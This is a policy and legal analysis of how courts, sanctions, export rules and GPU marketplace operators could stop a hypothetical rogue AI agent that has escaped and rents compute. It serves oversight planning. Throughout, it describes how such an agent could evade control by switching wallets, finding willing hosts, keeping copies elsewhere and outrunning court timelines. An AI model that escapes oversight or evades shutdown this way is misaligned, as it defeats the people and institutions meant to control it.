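| Can it keep the tenant from returning? | Hardly. A new address is free. | Partly. A tenant needs a new email address and usually a new card. |
| Is there a route to the same machines that avoids the operator? | Yes. The command line is one, and it needs only AKT and a willing host. | Yes. A banned customer can switch to the command line or Console Air. |

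A ban from Console would therefore stop an agent only until it got some AKT. If it had a wallet ready, it could be back on the same host's machine within minutes, and the host might not realise it was the same tenant.

Overclock Labs' best response to such an agent would probably be to warn the hosts. It could publish the agent's addresses and a description of its container, and ask the 64 or so hosts to close the agent's leases and ignore its orders. This would be much faster than a vote and would need no new software. But each host could refuse, and the agent would need only one willing host with a large enough GPU.

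## What a court order could make each operator do

Each of the four operators can refuse or stop at least some tenants, but no court appears to have ordered one of them to do so. The closest precedents are Microsoft's lawsuits against cybercriminals it can't identify ("John Does" in American courts). Its Digital Crimes Unit has filed about 40 cases since 2008, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026). The court orders often require hosting companies and domain registrars (firms that sell website addresses) to help, even though those firms have done nothing wrong. A well-prepared plaintiff can get such an order one to three days after filing. Against a rogue agent, the plaintiff would also have to describe the tenant well enough for the operator to find it, and do so before the agent moved.

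### Disclosing, preserving and stopping

Making an operator hand over records about a tenant is easier than making it stop serving the tenant. Federal investigators can use a subpoena, often without a judge's approval, to get a customer's name, IP addresses and payment details from a cloud provider. To read the customer's files, they generally need a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe they will find evidence of a crime. Since 2018, American providers have had to produce data they control even when the servers are abroad. These rules would probably cover Vast.ai's account records. The agent's own files would be harder to get because they are on a host's disk, and an American search warrant has no force if that host is in another country.

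A private company can't get a warrant, but it can send subpoenas. Normally it must first meet with the other side to plan the case, which is impossible while the defendant is unknown, so it asks the judge for expedited discovery, or permission to demand records early. *JustM2J LLC v. Brewer* (2025) concerned attacks on users of Bittensor, a decentralized AI network, allegedly by three named people and one John Doe. The judge refused a restraining order but allowed some early discovery. Such records can help identify defendants. Microsoft (2025) used its investigation and discovery to replace some John Does with real names in a case about software for bypassing the safety guardrails of AI services.

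A provider may delete records before anyone asks for them. Federal investigators can send it a letter requiring it to keep what it has for 90 days, and can renew the request. They would need to act quickly with Vast.ai, which deletes some data automatically. A badly worded order could also lead the company to destroy an instance, and the evidence on it, instead of stopping it. A careful order would tell the company to stop the instance, keep the disk, and turn off automatic deletion.

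### Whom an injunction binds

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing something. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the defendant and can last until the case ends. Private plaintiffs normally have to put up security in case the order turns out to be wrong. The federal government is exempt, according to the text of the rule published by EDRM, an organisation for people who handle electronic evidence.

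Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, quoted in full in *One11 Imports v. NuOp* (2016), these orders bind only the parties, their officers, employees, agents and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, provided they have actual notice of the order. A marketplace that rents GPUs to the defendant would usually be bound only if it counted as being in active concert with the defendant.

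An injunction against a customer doesn't automatically bind the company that serves it. In *Regal Knitwear v. NLRB*, a 1945 decision available from OpenJurist, the Supreme Court ruled that courts can't use an injunction to punish people who act independently and whose rights no court has decided. LexPlug's *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach* summarises a 2015 New York case about copycat versions of the music site Grooveshark, one of which used Cloudflare. The judge in that case, however, held that an injunction binds a provider that knows about it and directly helps the defendant break it, even if the service is automated. On that reasoning, Vast.ai would risk contempt of court if it received an order against a tenant and left the tenant's instances running.

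Plaintiffs can't always name the intermediaries in the order. In *McGraw Hill LLC v. Doe 1* (2020), the plaintiffs' draft order singled out service providers. The judge struck that wording because the providers had not had a chance to be heard, reasoning that the order would bind any provider in active concert with the defendants anyway. An operator could therefore receive an order that doesn't mention it and have to work out whether it must obey.

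Unlike the defendants in these cases, a rogue AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it. A plaintiff can sue the John Does who launched it, but if the agent has escaped, they may no longer control it. It would then be hard to argue that an operator was in active concert with people who had nothing to do with the lease. The plaintiff could sue the operator itself, but would need a legal claim against it. No court seems to have decided this point.

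### Making an innocent company help

The All Writs Act, which dates from 1789, may offer prosecutors a way around the problem. It lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. The leading case on applying the Act to innocent companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977).

In March 1976 the FBI was investigating an illegal gambling business at an address in Manhattan. A judge allowed agents to connect pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials, to two telephones for up to 20 days, and ordered the phone company to help. The company supplied some information but refused to lease the spare lines the FBI needed to hide the devices. Agents spent four days searching the neighbourhood for another place to put them and found none.

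The Supreme Court upheld the order, though only by five votes to four on this point. The majority reasoned that the company was not far removed from the case, since there was probable cause to believe criminals were using its lines. Helping would take little effort, the FBI would pay for it, and the company already used pen registers for its own purposes. The surveillance also could not succeed without the company's help. But the majority accepted that courts may not impose unreasonable burdens on third parties.

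Much of this reasoning would apply to Vast.ai or io.net. Their systems stop containers routinely, and sending one more command would take almost no effort. Prosecutors might not need to name a defendant, because the 1976 order concerned two telephones. They would still need probable cause to believe that somebody had committed a crime, which could be difficult to establish if the agent had acted without anyone's instructions. The Supreme Court also relied on the phone company being a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and GPU marketplaces have no such duty.

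The case gives less support for making a company write new software. In 2016 the FBI wanted Apple to create software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone, then found another way in. This left open how far the government can compel an unwilling company, as GBH's *How a Gambling Case Does and Doesn't Apply to the iPhone Debate* (2016) had anticipated. Ordering Overclock Labs to develop a version of Akash that ignored one tenant would be more like the demand on Apple than the demand for telephone lines.

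A company can also cause delay by resisting. The New York phone company supplied the lines on 9 April, three weeks after the judge's order, once two courts had refused to suspend the order.

### Microsoft's case against Fox Tempest

Fox Tempest, a criminal service that Microsoft sued in May 2026, made malware look like legitimate software. It charged customers $5,000 to $9,500 to sign their files with certificates obtained by fraud from Microsoft's signing system. Early in 2026 it began running on virtual machines rented from Cloudzy, a hosting company, which makes the case similar to one about an agent on rented GPUs.

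Microsoft sued four John Does. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* (2026) explains that two of them had allegedly opened more than 580 fraudulent accounts and sold code-signing certificates to the other two and to other criminals. Microsoft's claims included computer fraud, racketeering, trademark infringement and breach of contract. It could bring these claims because the group had abused its systems and its name. A case against a rogue agent would need a plaintiff with a comparable injury, such as a developer whose model somebody had stolen.

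Microsoft filed the case in New York on 5 May and got its first order three days later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Fox Tempest for Providing Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* (2026). Microsoft redirected Fox Tempest's domains to its own server, disabled hundreds of virtual machines with Cloudzy's help, and took down about 1,000 accounts. It announced the results on 19 May, so the shutdown came between 3 and 14 days after filing.

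On 22 May the judge granted a preliminary injunction directing Cloudzy and the registrar GoDaddy to prevent the defendants from controlling a domain name. The judge also saw a need to preserve the virtual machines because they could contain evidence. Microsoft had tried to deal with the problem on its own by revoking more than 200 certificates in October 2025, and the judge treated the failure of that attempt as a reason to intervene.

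It isn't clear how much of Cloudzy's help was compulsory. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes the company as US-based, while Infosecurity Magazine places it in Dubai. If Cloudzy is based in Dubai, a New York judge might have struggled to force it to help, so its willingness to cooperate would have mattered a good deal.

The first order can come even faster. Microsoft sued five John Does in Florida on 10 June 2026 over two hacking tools, Amadey and StealC. The docket on Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026) lists a restraining order and permission for expedited discovery the next day, and an injunction on 7 July. Microsoft asked that registrars and registries transfer or disable the group's domains, block any changes to them, and preserve the contents.

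These times don't include preparation. Microsoft had been tracking Amadey with several security companies before it sued, and its investigators had dealt undercover with Fox Tempest's sellers. A plaintiff who learned of a rogue agent on the morning it attacked would not have done any of this work.

Many of these orders also depend on domain names. *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that Microsoft won an order in October 2026 redirecting the domains of three phishing platforms. An agent that only rents GPUs doesn't need a domain, so the shutdown of Fox Tempest's virtual machines is a better model. Google relied on both Rule 65 and the All Writs Act as the legal basis for its action against BadBox 2.0, a network of more than ten million hijacked devices, according to the court's order (Justia, 2025).

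### When there is no company to serve

Vast.ai, io.net and Overclock Labs are companies, so a plaintiff knows whom to serve with legal papers. But Akash's blockchain could keep running if Overclock Labs, the company behind it, closed. *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* is the nearest precedent for suing what remained.

Ooki DAO was a decentralized autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions by voting with tokens. It ran software for borrowing money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. The founders had transferred control of the software from their company to the DAO, partly hoping to put it beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, sued the DAO in California for running an illegal trading platform. The DAO had no office or registered agent, so the CFTC sent the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website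 and posted a notice in its online forum.

Crypto organisations objected that a DAO was only software and that nobody could serve papers on it. In December 2022, the judge ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people acting together for a common purpose, and that the CFTC could sue it as one. He also had the CFTC serve the two founders, who held tokens. The DAO never appeared in court. In June 2023, nearly nine months after the case began, the judge entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down.

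The CFTC's case against the DAO showed that a group can be sued even if it has no company. Website hosts and domain registrars could carry out the order against the DAO's website, but they didn't run the public blockchains where its programs remained. A similar judgment against Akash's token-holders could take down a website without affecting the agent's lease, which would still take a software upgrade to close.

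Naming the larger validators individually would be more practical. Many validators on blockchains of this type are businesses with public names, and on Akash those with a third of the stake could block an address. It is an open question whether a validator that processes everybody's transactions is in active concert with one user. The judge in the Grooveshark case thought automation was no excuse, but Cloudflare had a customer it could identify and drop, whereas a validator has no such relationship with the agent.

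### A foundation in the Cayman Islands

Render's foundation is easy to find but harder to compel. Its terms for tenants on Dispersed list a postal address for legal notices in Grand Cayman, care of Leeward Management. The terms also give the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands exclusive jurisdiction over disputes between tenants and the foundation that don't go to arbitration. Someone harmed by an agent never agreed to those terms and could sue in the United States, where the foundation does business. But if the foundation ignored a U.S. court's order, the plaintiff would probably need a Cayman court to enforce it.

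Cayman courts generally enforce a foreign judgment only when it is final. A temporary restraining order is not final, so the plaintiff would have to ask the Grand Court for its own order. The court can grant emergency relief in support of a foreign case, and it can make an innocent company disclose records about a wrongdoer who used its services. American prosecutors could instead use a 1986 treaty that covers criminal evidence in the Cayman Islands. A treaty request passes through officials in both places and could easily take weeks or months, while an emergency application to the Grand Court could be much quicker.

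Microsoft faced a similar problem in January 2026 with RedVDS, which rented virtual computers to criminals for as little as $24 a month. A British provider hosted the infrastructure, so Microsoft went to court in Britain as well as Florida. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals* calls it the first major legal action by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit outside the United States. German and other European police seized servers in the same operation, according to Euronews' *Global police operation disrupts AI-powered cybercrime subscription behind $40 million losses* (2026). Legal action in several countries can therefore work, but it takes planning and willing local authorities.

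Relying on an American order alone is risky. In *Next Investments, LLC v. Bank of China* (2021), a plaintiff asked a court to hold banks in contempt for not freezing money at their foreign branches. The Second Circuit upheld the denial of that request, partly because there was "a fair ground of doubt" that the orders covered those branches. It also noted that nobody had tried to enforce the orders against the banks before the contempt request.

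Asking the foundation directly might be faster. Its contracts already let it end the agent's jobs and hand over data, so it could act on a copy of an American order the same day. A plaintiff could also go to the hosts, who have their own right to suspend a tenant. Many hosts are in the United States, where a judge can order them to act without the Grand Court's help.

### An order against an unnamed agent

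Suppose a developer discovers that someone has stolen one of its models and that an agent running the model is breaking into other companies' computers. Investigators have found only two identifiers: a wallet address that pays for the agent's GPUs and the digest of its container image. The digest is a code calculated from the image's contents, and changing a single byte of the image produces a different one.

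The developer sues John Does 1–5, whom it accuses of stealing the model and launching the agent. It gets a restraining order on Thursday, as quickly as in Fox Tempest. The order requires everyone it binds to stop serving the workload that uses this wallet and this image, preserve the records, and disclose who opened the account. The developer sends it to all four operators.

| Operator | Finding the agent | What the operator could do itself | What it would have to ask of hosts |
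|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Search rental records for the image. The payment firms may have the wallet address. | Stop the instances, cancel the keys, freeze the credit, and hand over IP addresses and transfers. | Stop the container on any machine it can't reach, and keep the disk. |
| Render | Search Dispersed jobs for the image, if it keeps a record. Tenants normally pay by card, so the wallet may match nothing. | End the jobs and disable the account, if it accepts the American order. | Save a copy of the disk, then check for anything left outside the container. |
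| io.net | Search for the wallet if the agent paid in crypto. An image search could miss partners' machines and encrypted ones. | Close the account and its clusters, and hand over login and payment records. | Stop containers on machines that ignore its commands. Partners might have to shut down theirs. |
| Akash | Look up the wallet's leases on the public blockchain. Overclock Labs may know the image only if the agent used Console. | Close the leases if it manages the wallet. Otherwise, identify the hosts and forward the order. | Close the leases, preserve the files, and refuse new orders from the address. |

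Vast.ai and io.net could probably do the most to comply on the day the order arrived. The Render Network Foundation might act just as quickly, but it could also wait for an order from a Cayman court.

On Akash, an email from Overclock Labs forwarding the order could be enough to notify hosts, because Rule 65 requires actual notice but not formal delivery. An American host that read the email and kept the agent running would risk contempt, on the reasoning in the Grooveshark case. Overclock Labs could warn all 64 or so hosts, including those that hadn't yet run the agent. Hosts outside the United States would have less reason to worry.

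The developer might not be able to find the agent with either identifier. Akash and Solana addresses have different formats, so an Akash address wouldn't match an agent's Solana payments to io.net. The image might be a public one that thousands of tenants use to run language models, with the stolen weights downloaded afterwards. If Vast.ai stopped every instance using that image, nearly all the tenants affected would be innocent.

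The wording "this wallet and this image" is narrow enough to avoid that, but it might let the agent escape, because an operator could reasonably think the order didn't cover a new wallet running the same image. If the developer instead asked for an order against "any AI agent acting in a similar way", operators wouldn't know which customers it covered. That order would probably violate Rule 65(d), which requires an injunction to describe the forbidden acts specifically and in reasonable detail.

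A better order would describe a chain of evidence. It could also cover any account that received money directly from the named wallet, used the same API key, or ran an image containing the stolen weights. Operators could check the first two, but they couldn't always check for the weights, especially on encrypted machines. The judge could also let the developer return to court to add new identifiers. Microsoft got a supplementary injunction in one of its cases after defendants in Vietnam rebuilt their service in defiance of the first one, according to its law firm, Cahill (2024).

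Timing would be a bigger problem than wording. At the $96 a day assumed earlier for two A100s, three days of computing would cost the agent $288. An agent with copies elsewhere could have abandoned both identifiers long before Thursday. Even the one-day order in the Amadey case would be slow compared with how quickly such an agent could move. In an emergency, the developer should therefore ask the operators on Monday to use their own contractual powers, then rely on the court order to obtain records and deal with anyone who refuses.

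### What takedowns have achieved

The best measurements of what happens after a takedown come from DDoS-for-hire sites, also called booters. These sites sell attacks that flood websites or home connections with traffic to knock them offline, often for a few dollars a month. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) covers two waves of police action against booters. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those operating. On 5 May 2023 the police seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of them already hit in the first wave.

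Some of the researchers had worked with the police on the operation, which gave them unusual access. The seized domains led to a warning page that the researchers ran, so they could count visitors. They also copied the attack totals posted on booter sites every Monday, followed the operators' Telegram channels, and used three outside datasets of attacks. They then compared the number of attacks each week with the number expected from the trend and the season.

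Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned, after a median of 42 hours. Most used a new domain that looked like the old one, but the new domains received 80–90% less traffic than the old ones.

Attacks fell after the first wave in all four datasets:

| Dataset | What it records | Weekly attacks before and after | Drop in the model |
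|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | Attacks that use UDP, the method most associated with booters | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot | The same kind of attack, seen by different sensors | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout | UDP attacks on a security company's customers | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own totals | Attacks of all kinds | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

The last column comes from the study's statistical model, which uses the logarithm of the number of attacks. For Hopscotch, the coefficient for the first wave is −0.4991, and e<sup>−0.4991</sup> is about 0.61, so attacks were 39% below the expected level. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3% to about 62% below. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so Vu and colleagues treat the measured effect as an upper bound.

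The effect lasted at most about six weeks. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the four datasets. New booters replaced some of those that had gone, and two that accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks survived both waves. Operators also became less dependent on American companies. The share of seized domains that had been registered in the United States fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second, though the second figure is based on only 13 domains.

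An earlier operation had a similar weakness. The FBI and its partners seized 15 booter sites in December 2018. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that three days later, one of them had enough traffic on a new domain to enter a list of the world's million most popular websites. Its operator had registered that domain six months before the seizure. The researchers' old login still worked, so the customer database had evidently survived.

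Microsoft's results are harder to judge because it mostly counts what it removed. In the Amadey and StealC case, it disrupted more than 200 control servers and cut the criminals off from more than 18,000 infected computers. That is about an eighth of the 140,000 infections it linked to the two tools in the first half of May, though the counts cover different periods. After the action against Fox Tempest, Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) reported that customers were complaining and the operators were trying to move to another signing service. Microsoft has not published a comparison with what would have happened without these lawsuits.

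A booter that loses its domain loses less than an evicted agent does. Its servers and customer records may be intact, and the operator needs only a new domain. An agent whose container stops loses its processor, and it can't come back if it has no copy elsewhere. Fox Tempest is a closer comparison because Microsoft disabled the machines as well as the website.

An agent would recover more easily in other ways. Returning booters suffered because customers couldn't find them or no longer trusted them. An agent needs customers only if it earns its money from them, and one with enough money saved could run for weeks without any. Fear of arrest also seems to have deterred booter operators, since 23 of the first 48 booters never returned and some of their operators wrote about the risk, but arresting an agent's creator might not stop the agent. The median recovery time of 19 hours was for people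 who had to notice the seizure, decide what to do and often buy a domain, while an agent with a copy ready could rent another GPU in minutes.

Microsoft's earlier case against Vietnamese defendants is probably the best guide to what would happen if a tenant came back under new names. The defendants had used bots to create hundreds of millions of fraudulent email accounts, and they rebuilt despite the first injunction. A court could at least name them and threaten them with penalties. If the tenant were an agent that nobody controls, a second injunction would work only through the companies and hosts that received it.

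## Sanctions, export controls and customer identification

The US government can also forbid an operator to serve someone, and it doesn't need a judge's approval to do so. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organisations with whom Americans may not do business. OFAC doesn't have to warn them or hold a hearing, and the ban takes effect as soon as it publishes a name. But OFAC may have no name to publish if the customer is an AI agent that nobody controls.

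### How a listing binds an operator

Most sanctions listings are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries and their nationals during a declared emergency. The restrictions apply to US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. That includes Vast.ai, Overclock Labs, probably io.net, and every host on American soil. Render's Cayman foundation has a better argument that the restrictions don't apply to it, though they do apply to its American staff and hosts. The sanctions clauses in the Homenode and Dispersed terms make it easier to remove a user but don't create these duties.

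If OFAC listed a Vast.ai customer, the company would have to stop serving the account, freeze any credit instead of refunding it, and report the frozen property within ten business days. The same would apply to any customer at least half owned by listed people. Since November 2018, OFAC has published crypto wallet addresses belonging to listed people. These addresses help companies recognize listed people, but dealing with a listed person's other wallets is prohibited too.

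Civil liability is strict, so a company can owe a penalty even if it didn't know who the customer was. In 2025 the maximum penalty for each violation was about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Criminal punishment requires a wilful violation. OFAC usually settles for far less than the maximum and considers how hard the company tried to comply.

BitPay, one of the firms that handle cryptocurrency for Vast.ai, paid a sanctions settlement in February 2021. Between 2013 and 2018 it had processed 2,102 payments, worth about $129,000, from people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. BitPay had screened its own customers, the merchants. It also had information on where the merchants' buyers were, including IP addresses in the later years, but didn't use it to block them. The maximum penalty was nearly $620 million. BitPay paid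 $507,375, about four times the value of the payments.

This case concerned embargoed places rather than listed people, but the same liability rule applies to both. A marketplace that already records its customers' IP addresses, as Vast.ai does, would have little excuse for ignoring them. After the violations, BitPay began requiring a photo ID and a selfie from anyone paying $3,000 or more. The 30-day reserve for an agent with two A100s, $2,880 at the price assumed earlier, would have been just under that threshold.

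### An agent with no name to list

The executive order that OFAC uses for most cyber sanctions covers a "person", defined as an individual or an entity, which can be a company, partnership, group or other organisation. The definition doesn't mention software. In June 2025 President Trump limited the order to foreign persons, so it no longer covers an American who launches an agent from home.

If a foreign gang stole a model and launched the agent, OFAC could still list the gang and publish the agent's wallet as one of the gang's addresses. It could also list a foreign company that knowingly supplied the agent with machines or money. If the agent worked for a group already on the list, operators would have to refuse to serve it even without a new listing.

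None of this works well if the agent escaped by itself from an American developer, which may be the main victim. OFAC could publish a warning about the wallet, but it could freeze the money under the 1977 law only if a foreign country or national had an interest in it. The Treasury could perhaps argue that the agent and the people who helped it formed a group. That argument would be novel, and OFAC appears never to have listed an AI agent or anything like one.

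The agent could get around even a valid listing by switching to a new wallet, which is also the main weakness of the court order described earlier. Strict liability gives companies a reason to look for connected wallets, which a narrowly worded injunction may not, but it does not help them find a wallet that has no visible link to the old one.

### Hosting companies on the list

OFAC can sanction the owner of the machines instead of the customer renting them. In 2025 it sanctioned three Russian "bulletproof" hosting firms, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about them.

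On 11 February the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Zservers, which had supplied servers to the ransomware gang LockBit. The same week, after a separate investigation, Dutch police took 127 of the company's servers in Amsterdam offline, which sanctions alone can't do.

Aeza Group's case shows what a sanctions listing can do without a raid. OFAC listed the company on 1 July 2025, together with four of its leaders, two affiliates in Russia and one in Britain. American suppliers and customers had to stop doing business with it. But the security company Silent Push reported that Aeza's internet addresses began moving around 20 July to a network run by Hypercore, a British company. That autumn, Recorded Future, another security company, reported that a German network firm was still carrying about half of Aeza International's address ranges. The American ban did not bind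 the German firm, though foreign suppliers that help a listed company risk being listed too.

OFAC listed Hypercore on 19 November 2025, calling it a front for Aeza. Aeza had begun moving in less than three weeks, and the Hypercore listing came four months later. Also on 19 November, the three governments sanctioned Media Land, a St Petersburg firm that had served LockBit and other ransomware gangs. There seems to be no comparable public account of where Media Land's customers went.

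A sanctions listing would hurt a GPU host more than it hurt Aeza if the host depended on an American marketplace for customers. Vast.ai would have to remove the host and freeze its earnings. American tenants would have to leave, and most others would probably leave too once the host's offer disappeared. But a rogue agent might stay and pay the host directly. The machine would still be running, and its owner would have fewer customers to lose by keeping the agent.

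On Akash, a host on a sanctions list could still bid for orders on the blockchain. American tenants could not lawfully accept those bids, but the software would not stop anyone from doing so.

### Tornado Cash and software nobody can change

The best-known attempt to sanction software on a blockchain targeted Tornado Cash, a set of Ethereum programs that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users deposit coins in a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address. OFAC sanctioned it on 8 August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers.

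Companies reacted within hours. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed the project's pages and suspended developers' accounts. Overclock Labs' command-line tool and list of nodes are also on GitHub, so sanctions on Akash could make them harder to get.

The pools kept running because no company could switch them off, though many of the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks began leaving out transactions involving the listed addresses. At the peak in November 2022, about 79% of new blocks came through services that excluded these transactions. With 21% of blocks still open and a new block every 12 seconds, such a transaction would have waited about a minute on average. Even under the threat of federal penalties, partial refusal by validators produced only a delay, as it would on Akash.

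Six users of Tornado Cash, with money from the crypto exchange Coinbase, sued the Treasury. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a Texas judge ruled against them in August 2023. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision on 26 November 2024, and its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. The 1977 law lets the government block *property* in which a foreign person has an interest.
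2. Property has to be something that somebody can own, and an owner can keep others out.
3. In 2020 more than a thousand volunteers had taken part in a procedure that permanently removed anyone's ability to change the main pools.
4. Since then nobody, including the developers, had been able to stop anyone from using those pools.
5. The pools were therefore not property, and OFAC had exceeded its powers by listing them.

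The Treasury argued that its regulations define property to include contracts and services. The judges answered that an unchangeable smart contract is not a contract in that sense, because no second party agrees to anything, and not a service, because it is only a tool for providing one. They didn't decide whether Tornado Cash was an "entity", the question that would matter most for an AI agent.

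The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. It argued that the case was moot, but in April the Texas judge ruled the listing unlawful and barred the government from enforcing it. Roman Semenov, one of the founders, remained on the list.

Another founder, Roman Storm, faced charges of conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him on the money-transmitting charge and could not agree on the other two. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. In March 2026 prosecutors asked to retry him that October on the two undecided charges.

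Storm's prosecution shows the limits of *Van Loon*. Prosecutors focused on what Storm and the other founders did around the pools, such as running the website through which most people used the service and making money from it, so they didn't need to show that anyone owned the pools.

### What *Van Loon* would mean for Akash

*Van Loon* would protect Akash much less than it protected Tornado Cash. The ruling covers only programs that nobody can change, but in October 2025 Akash's validators replaced the software that runs its marketplace, and they could do so again. The Treasury could therefore argue that the validators or token-holders have enough control over the marketplace to make it property. Akash's defenders could reply that none of the roughly 100 validators owns it. No court seems to have settled this, and the Fifth Circuit's decisions bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana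 and Mississippi.

The planned move to Solana could change Overclock Labs' sanctions obligations, depending on who holds the key needed to upgrade the marketplace program. If the company kept the key, the Treasury would expect it to exclude tenants on the sanctions list. If the developers permanently gave up the key, the program would be much more like the Tornado Cash pools. That would offer legal protection, but nobody could repair the program, which is a serious drawback on a network that holds customers' deposits.

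*Van Loon* doesn't help a company that runs a service. If a customer of Console, Vast.ai or io.net is on the sanctions list, the company is dealing with that person directly. An American host on Akash is in the same position when it accepts an order. It can't lawfully rent a GPU to a listed tenant, even if the tenant found it through software that nobody controls.

### The chip rule of November 2026

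Since 2022, US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had taken the view in 2009 and again in 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

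*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule in force since 19 November, narrows that exception. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

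The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If an overseas data centre starts supplying these companies later, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. Data centres that were already supplying them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

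Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 2,400 A100s or 760 H100s.

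An ordinary host is far below the threshold, since a machine with eight H100s reaches about 1% of it. All of Akash's GPUs, a little over 1,000 in 2025, would reach less than half of it if they were all A100s. Render is closer, because the draft of RNP-021 allowed for capacity equal to 1,200 H200s. These have the same TPP as H100s, so Dispersed could pass the threshold if it rented nearly two-thirds of that capacity to Chinese companies.

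It is harder to say whether machines that belong to different hosts count together toward the threshold. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. io.net comes closest to this description because it joins GPUs from different owners into clusters, but its ability to assign work to all its machines probably doesn't make them a unified whole. Vast.ai has a stronger case for counting hosts separately, since their machines normally operate independently. On Akash, a shared blockchain records the leases but doesn't spread one tenant's work across hosts.

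Marketplace operators also don't usually own or ship the chips, so the duty to get a licence fits an overseas host better than the operator. A host in the United States that bought its GPUs there is probably outside the new control, because it hasn't exported anything. An operator could still be liable, since export law already forbids helping someone else to break it. If io.net knowingly assembled a thousand H100s in Singapore for a Chinese company, not owning them would be a weak defence.

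Under the export regulations, a person "knows" something if they are aware of a high probability of it, and deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. Under the new rule, data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. But an Akash host sees only a tenant's wallet address, and a Vast.ai host has no established way to ask a tenant anything. To comply, a large overseas host would need the marketplace to identify tenants, or would have to stop using it.

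Suppliers may push hosts in the same direction before BIS does. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, relays a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips have told neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) they will get no chips if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms. This condition is far stricter than the rule itself. A data centre that rents its spare machines to anonymous customers would struggle to promise this.

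An earlier BIS rule, published in January, also made customer checks a condition of selling some advanced chips. The licence applicant must show that the final recipient will screen remote users, and must list any in China, Russia, Iran and five other places (Federal Register, 2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) expects more legislation from Congress, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would add control over remote use to export law.

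The November rule would affect a rogue agent only if data centres responded by asking every customer for identification. The agent has no owner and therefore no headquarters, and its two A100s have a combined TPP of 9,984, less than 0.1% of the threshold.

### The proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring such identification directly. U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers before opening an account. They would have to collect:

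- the customer's name and address, and the places from which the customer would use the service;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the means of payment, including any crypto wallet address;
- the IP addresses from which the customer connects.

Providers would also have to verify a customer's identity, through documents or other means, and keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used. They would need written procedures specifying when they would refuse or close an account if they couldn't form a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would have to tell the department how they planned to stop unverified foreign customers from opening new accounts.

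These provisions suit the problem of a rogue agent better than sanctions, which require OFAC to decide that a customer is dangerous and then name it. Under the proposal, a provider could refuse an agent simply because no person was behind the application.

A customer could also claim to be American. The proposed rule would exempt accounts whose customer and beneficial owners (the people who control the customer or own at least a quarter of it) are all US persons. Providers would have to use reasonable diligence to check such a claim, but could largely choose how. If a provider accepted an American billing address and a payment card as proof, a stolen card might be enough.

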